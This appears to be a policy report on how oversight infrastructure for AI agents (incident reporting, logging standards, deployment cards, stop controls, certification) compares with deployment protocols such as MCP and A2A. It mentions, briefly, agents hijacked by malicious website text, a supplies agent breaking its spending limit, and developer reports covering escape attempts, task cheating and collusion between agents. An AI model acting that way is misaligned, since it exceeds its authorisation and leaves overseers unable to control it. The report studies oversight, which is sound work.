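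The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions, such as unauthorised financial transactions, that nobody instructed and that breach the operator's policies or controls. If the supplies agent broke its $500 limit and the shop shipped 120 cartridges, that might count, depending on whether a $4,800 order is "significant". If the ordering server blocked the order, it might be a "near-miss". The agencies also want organisations to track near-misses because they can reveal a weak control before anyone loses money.

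An agent that follows malicious text on a website falls outside the definition of a control incident, because an attacker instructed it. The hijacking of Chan's inventory agents would therefore count as a cyberattack. The distinction helps investigators find the cause, but a tally of control incidents would leave out one of the most likely ways for agents to do harm. The agencies also leave a common severity score to future work, so two companies could rate the same event quite differently.

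Some of the advice is cheap enough for any firm to follow. The agencies recommend a way to block or end an agent's activity quickly, regular drills, and a channel for outsiders to report problems. The channel matters because the victim may learn of a problem before the agent's operator does, as happened at Hugging Face. The supplies firm could give its shops a phone number for questions about odd orders.

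Few organisations have practised responding to an AI incident. *Adopted, Not Rehearsed* (Hinton, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 1,800 security professionals by ISACA, a professional association. In the survey, 64 percent had never rehearsed an AI incident, 8 percent held regular drills, and 17 percent included AI in broader cybersecurity exercises. Almost half said that their organisation had no plan for AI incidents or that they didn't know of one. ISACA sells training, so it may have an interest in reporting a shortfall, and the survey asked about AI in general rather than agents. Even so, the shortfall is large for such a simple question.

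In May, NIST heard similar concerns at a workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces its report IR 8621, lists gaps in preparedness and unclear responsibilities among developers, deployers and users. NIST plans to update its guidelines on cybersecurity incidents and explore new resources for model developers. The workshop slides, *AI Incident Management*, separate attacks on AI systems from harm caused by AI misuse or malfunction. Established guidance already covers much of how to handle attacks, but a developer, a deployer and a shop could each reasonably expect one of the others to handle a malfunction.

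The supplies firm can test this itself in an afternoon by placing a fake order for 120 cartridges through a test copy of the shop and timing how long staff take to notice the order, stop the agent and find the developer's emergency contact.

### Regular reports on deployed models

Incident reports describe single events, usually the worst ones, so they cannot show how often a model misbehaves. Hadfield and colleagues propose that developers also publish "model deployment cards", regular reports on how their models behave after release. One part would cover use outside the company, including misuse, incidents reported to the police, and the model's reliability and honesty towards users. The other would cover use inside the company, including any escape attempts, cheating on tasks and signs of collusion between agents. Developers could publish a card each quarter and reserve sensitive details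 for auditors or regulators.

This would help with harms too rare for any customer to measure. The supplies firm needs about 3,000 error-free runs to rule out an error rate of 0.1 percent, while a large developer can observe millions of tasks. Hadfield and colleagues add that developers already have most of the data, and if one starts publishing, others may feel pressure to follow. Anthropic has gone some way towards this by publishing risk reports every three to six months, and it says it wants to report on model behaviour more often between releases.

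However, the developer that looks hardest for problems will report the most. A company that found 50 incidents in 10 million tasks would look worse than one that found five in 100,000, even though its incident rate would be a tenth as high. Cards would therefore need to state how many tasks the developer examined and how it searched them, and an outside auditor would need to check both. Otherwise, a company could improve its card by monitoring less.

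## Comparing how fast deployment and oversight infrastructure are maturing

Whether oversight infrastructure appears to be maturing more slowly than deployment infrastructure depends on which examples are compared. Deployment cards are still only a proposal, while two-thirds of the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed already supported MCP at the end of 2025, which suggests that oversight is behind. But more than three times as many agents in the same index had a documented stop control as supported A2A, which suggests the opposite.

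A fairer comparison includes how many agents each system covers, whether anyone has to use it, and when it reached each stage of maturity: proposal, draft, published specification, working product, wide use, and requirement by law or contract.

### Ten systems on one ladder

The table's counts out of 30 come from the index, so they are nearly a year old, and newer systems may have improved since then.

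| System | Kind | First proposal or draft | Published specification | Working product | Coverage | Must anyone use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Deployment | November 2024 | November 2024 | November 2024 | 20 of 30 agents | No |
| A2A | Deployment | April 2025 | April 2025 (version 1.0 in March 2026) | By the end of 2025 | 6 of 30 agents | No |
| AP2 | Deployment | September 2025 | September 2025 (version 0.2 in April 2026) | No verified use outside Google by July 2026 | Unknown | No |
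| Visa and Mastercard agent schemes | Deployment | April 2025 | Networks' own rules, 2025 | By late 2025 | At most 0.4% of online purchases | Only companies that join |
| OAuth 2.0 tokens | Deployment | 2010 | 2012 | 2010 | Wide use on the web; share of agents unknown | No |
| OpenTelemetry's AI conventions | Oversight | 2024 | Still in development in late 2025 | By 2025 | 10 of 30 agents gave detailed traces in any format | No |
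| ISO/IEC 24970 on logging | Oversight | March 2024 | Final draft by June 2026 | None | None | No, but the EU will require logs from December 2027 |
| AIUC-1 certificate | Oversight | 2025 | 2025 | 2025 | Unknown; 3 of 30 agents had documented outside testing of any kind | Only if a customer or insurer insists |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Oversight | 2021 (EU proposal) | 2024 (EU AI Act) | August 2025 | Developers of the largest models | Yes, in the EU and California |
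| Agent registry | Oversight | 2024 for agent IDs, August 2026 for a full design | None | None | None | No |

How quickly a specification is developed seems to depend at least as much on who writes it as on what it is for. Anthropic and Google released protocols that others could build on immediately, and the start-up behind AIUC-1 introduced its certificate in the same year as A2A and AP2. Committees are slower, whatever the specification is for. The logging standard that ISO/IEC registered as a project in March 2024 took more than two years to reach its final draft. The Internet Engineering Task Force has been working since 2020 on OAuth 2.1, which tightens the rules for access tokens, and Blycha and colleagues list it as still a draft.

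The top of the ladder can also mislead, because legislators step in where they expect companies not to act by themselves. Developers supported MCP without a law requiring it. Incident reporting is therefore the only system in the table that the law requires, although the requirement covers few companies. It does have some force. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

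### Weak points in the comparison

Deciding which stage a system has reached takes judgment. *AgentStripes* (2026), which proposes its own maturity model, found that none of the agent maturity models it examined came with a report of how well assessors agreed on a level. In the table above, a company's first public version counts as a published specification. If only a version 1.0 counted, A2A's date would move to March 2026 and AP2 would still be a draft, so deployment would look slower.

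Some systems serve both deployment and oversight. AP2 lets an agent pay, but it also produces signed evidence of what the user approved. If AP2 is counted as oversight, then a major oversight system appeared only five months after A2A.

Outsiders cannot see most private oversight tools. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID requires a human sponsor for every agent and logs each agent's actions under that agent's own identity. Blycha and colleagues rank it among the most mature products of its kind, but the logs stay inside the customer's systems, so public indexes cannot count them. This lack of visibility probably makes oversight look less developed than it is, because companies like to announce the protocols they support and have less reason to describe their monitoring.

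Publication can have the opposite effect and make oversight look more developed than it is. A published standard may not be in use, or may leave the hardest work to the organizations that adopt it. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites an AIUC-1 control to "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions" and points out that such standards specify what to control but not how to enforce it.

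Many people who describe the gap are also promoting a remedy for it. Blycha and colleagues are promoting their own legal architecture. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), the audit company Eticas describes audits by different providers as not yet comparable and offers a taxonomy to make them so. They may well be right, but the index's counts deserve more weight than a general verdict from anyone promoting a remedy.

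### What an 18-month cycle means

A standard also has to suit the agents that exist when it comes out. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) over *T* months. With METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, an 18-month standards cycle gives:

18 / 3.6 = 5 doublings, and 2⁵ = 32

Agents could go from completing one-hour tasks when a committee begins work to completing 32-hour tasks by the time it finishes. METR has measured similar growth, with the length of tasks agents can complete rising as much as 27-fold in the 20 months to November 2026, although the later tasks were new and harder.

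The answer depends heavily on the length of the cycle and the rate of progress. At METR's rate, the eight months between MCP's November 2025 and July 2026 revisions would allow nearly a fivefold change, and the 27 months that the ISO/IEC logging standard took to reach its final draft would allow about a 180-fold change. If progress slowed to one doubling every seven months, an 18-month cycle would allow only a sixfold change.

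However, a standard's usefulness does not fall in proportion to task length. A rule that the log must contain the quantity in every order works as well for long tasks as for short ones, but a rule that a person must read the whole log works much less well for long tasks. If the supplies agent's 40-step record grew 32-fold to 1,280 steps, reading it at 10 seconds a step would take three and a half hours instead of seven minutes.

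Europe's standards have already been through more than one such cycle. The European Commission requested them 18 months before Anthropic released MCP. When the work ran late, a new request moved the deadline to August 2026, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. CEN and CENELEC (2025), two of the European standards bodies, then adopted an exceptional measure that lets a draft skip the formal vote if it passes public consultation. Any comments are held over for the next version.

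The change seems to have helped a little. The standard on quality management went to consultation in late 2025, and Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July 2026. But Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the standards on human oversight and logging as still under development. The European Commission must also review each published standard before listing it officially, according to its *General FAQ*.

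### Does oversight lag because outsiders get the benefit?

If Chan is right about incentives, companies will neglect oversight that mainly helps people other than their customers. He gives two precedents from finance. American regulators standardised trading halts only after the 1987 stock market crash, and the council that watches for risks to the whole financial system was created after the 2008 crisis.

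Reviews of agent infrastructure describe a similar imbalance. Blycha and colleagues, for example, see protocols maturing fast while legal responsibility remains unsettled. Otsuka and colleagues assessed identity standards in April 2026 and judged authentication the most mature part. They found that delegation worked in simple cases and that governance documents mostly identified problems without solving them.

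The index allows a more direct test, because it counts several features across the same 30 agents.

| Feature | Kind | Agents out of 30 | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP support | Deployment | 20 | The user and the developer |
| Documented way to stop or pause | Oversight | 20 | The user |
| Detailed traces of actions | Oversight | 10 | The user and any investigator |
| A2A support | Deployment | 6 | The user, once other agents support it |
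| Documented outside testing | Oversight | 3 | Buyers and people the agent might harm |
| Signed web requests | Both | 1 | Websites |

Stop controls are as common as MCP support, which would not be the case if oversight were simply slower. Features that users want are common and those that mostly help other people are rare, which fits Chan's explanation better. Six features are too few to prove this, and deciding who gains most from each is partly a matter of opinion. Still, the last row stands out because only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests, while six agents used browser names and network addresses that made them look like human visitors.

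Some of these gaps are hard to blame on missing technology. OAuth and SPIFFE were both available, yet in a survey cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9 percent of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, and 45.6 percent ran them on shared API keys.

Outsiders also have little say in how the main protocols develop. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) examines the Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after MCP and A2A. The foundation's charter allows at most eight top-tier members, each with a seat on the board, and all eight current members are companies. All second-tier members share one seat, and the lower tiers have none. By contrast, anyone can take part in the Internet Engineering Task Force, where a randomly selected committee appoints many of the leaders. Large companies still have considerable influence there because they can pay staff to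 attend.

The internet's history only partly supports the incentive explanation. Bucknall and colleagues compare several improvements that spread slowly even though the technology worked.

| System | What it does | Standard published | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Encrypts web traffic | 2000 | Half of the most popular sites still did not use it by default in 2017 |
| DNSSEC | Verifies the directory that turns website names into addresses | 2005 | Below 10% in 2026 |
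| RPKI | Checks who may announce a route for internet traffic | 2012 | Reached 50% only recently |
| IPv6 | Supplies many more internet addresses | 1998 | About 50% of users in 2026 |

The first three protect people, but IPv6 mainly lets more devices connect, and it has been just as slow. Early adopters of IPv6 paid to switch and gained little until others followed. A2A has the same problem because an agent can use it only with other agents that support it, whereas a company can use MCP immediately to connect an agent to its own files. So some of the apparent neglect of oversight is a coordination problem that also slows deployment infrastructure.

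### Do buyers, banks and insurers pull oversight along?

A more hopeful view is that oversight keeps up because customers refuse to buy agents without it. Stop controls fit this view, as does the finding that 25 of 30 agents have a documented compliance standard. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also finds that leading AI companies and major platforms have independently adopted similar controls.

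Blycha and colleagues describe a platform, announced by the chipmaker NVIDIA in September 2026, that confines each agent to a sandbox and checks every outgoing connection against the deployer's rules. More than 100 organisations were reportedly working with it, including JPMorganChase and Citi. This is good evidence that large buyers want to contain agents, though "working with" a platform may mean little more than trying it.

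Online card payments are the best historical precedent for this view. Online shops appeared in the mid-1990s, and by December 2004 the card networks had agreed a joint security standard, which they imposed on shops by contract. According to Bucknall and colleagues, card industry rules are also why payment pages used HTTPS long before most other pages did. The networks and banks had money at stake and the power to turn shops away. Progress was slower where the law had to act, and Europe did not require two proofs of identity for most online payments until September 2019.

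However, buyers mostly ask for proof about the risks they would bear themselves, such as poor data security. NVIDIA's platform also leaves gaps. Blycha and colleagues point out that such a system permits a connection to any supplier on the approved list, even if the order exceeds the agent's spending limit. The supplies agent could order 120 toner cartridges as readily as 12 unless the firm added its own check.

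Banks can demand evidence from their suppliers and still welcome a delay to their own duties. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks were glad the Act's rules for high-risk systems were postponed. Demand from banks therefore does not guarantee that oversight will reach their customers.

### Would earlier standards have fixed the wrong design?

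A lag may also be normal, and even useful, if nobody yet knows what a good standard would contain. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds no widely accepted standards for agents' audit logs or safety tests, and a committee that chose one now might choose badly.

The classic warning is OSI, a set of network standards that international committees designed in the 1980s, often before anyone had built a working version. Bucknall and colleagues recount that the European Community and the large computer makers IBM and DEC all backed it. Its rival, TCP/IP, was developed through repeated testing and was already spreading through universities. By the early 1990s, many of the committees writing OSI were organising their work by email over TCP/IP, which is still the basis of the internet.

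MCP has had a smaller failure of this kind. Its March 2025 version added an optional login system that relied on agents' software registering itself with each server. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study that found a flaw in this method on 96.6 percent of the servers tested, so a law requiring the method would have spread a mistake. MCP moved to a different approach that November.

But MCP still supports the old method, because removing it would break existing software. In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported that MCP's official software kits pass a start-up command to the operating system without checking it. One proposed fix would have stopped every existing server launched this way from starting as usual. Anthropic replied that the behavior was not a flaw in MCP, whose design assumes that the configuration is trustworthy, and that application developers were responsible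 for safeguards. Whoever is right, the fix would have disrupted far fewer servers when there were a hundred than when there were tens of thousands.

The case for waiting is stronger for detailed formats than for simple duties. A requirement to record every tool call would have been sensible in 2024 and would still be sensible now, whichever format became standard. Europe has postponed the logging duties along with the details, partly so that companies could see the standards first, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains. That is fair to companies, but it delays the first duties by 16 months, long enough for agents' task length to grow about 22-fold at METR's rate.

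Delay does not always produce learning, either. American states that were late to license drivers could copy tests that worked elsewhere, but only because others had tried them first. If few developers publish the results of outside tests or sign their agents' requests, the people who write later standards will have little to copy. For those two kinds of oversight, weak incentives explain the lag better than caution does, because workable methods exist but hardly anyone uses them.

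### What has closed such gaps before

HTTPS finally spread because of several changes within a few years. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, began giving away the certificates that websites need and automated their installation. Browsers started to warn people about unencrypted sites, and the US government told its agencies to support HTTPS on all federal websites by the end of 2016. These changes overlapped, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

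Bucknall and colleagues suggest equivalents for agents: free automatic scanning of MCP servers, a warning when an agent connects to an unverified one, and a rule at large companies and agencies that critical servers must be verified. Scanning might help with cases like an unofficial email tool that built up trust over 15 versions, then began secretly copying users' messages to an outside address. But scanners and warnings need an agreed definition of a safe server, and MCP still lacks many necessary security features.

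Public funding suits tools that everyone needs but nobody has much reason to sell. The US Defense Department paid for the development of TCP/IP. It also paid for a version that the University of California, Berkeley, distributed with its operating system from 1983, which helped TCP/IP spread through universities. Governments could similarly pay for open logging software or a shared set of agent tests. The money could also come from corporate sponsors and donors, which were the main sources of funding for Let's Encrypt.

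Law is more useful where one group would have to pay to protect another. Reid and colleagues identify gaps that neither single organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close. Europe's rule on online payments seems to have reduced fraud. A 2024 report by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank found that card fraud rates were about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the rule may not apply. Payments to distant countries are probably riskier anyway, so the rule may not account for the whole difference.

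Insurers can reward care without waiting for a law. The economists Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman studied an American car insurer that offered discounts to drivers who let it monitor their driving. Drivers became about 30 percent safer while monitored. An insurer could offer a similar discount to firms that share their agents' logs. The discount could persuade a firm to set tighter limits on its agents, though it would not make the agents themselves more careful.

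Contracts can also move losses to whoever failed to take a precaution. From October 2015, the main card networks made American shops without chip readers liable for most counterfeit fraud on chip cards. Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at shops with chip readers had fallen 76 percent by December 2018. Some criminals moved to online fraud, which chips do not prevent. A payment network could likewise make a shop that ignored the limits in an agent's mandate bear the loss.

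Oversight would spread faster if it helped agents gain access. *Delegation Rights* (2026) sets out an economic model in which platforms could not arbitrarily exclude a user's agent if it was certified. Developers would then have a commercial reason to submit to outside tests, because certified agents could enter shops that now block them. This is only theory so far, and it would depend on a certificate that shops had good reason to trust.

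Purchasing rules need the least infrastructure. In the mid-1980s the US government ordered 5,000 Ford Tempos with airbags for its fleet, when few American cars had them. The order gave Ford a guaranteed market, although new federal safety rules were also pushing carmakers toward airbags. A large buyer of agents could insist on exportable logs, notice before the model changes, and results from outside tests. The supplies firm has too little bargaining power to negotiate such terms alone, but it could choose a seller that already offers them to bigger customers.
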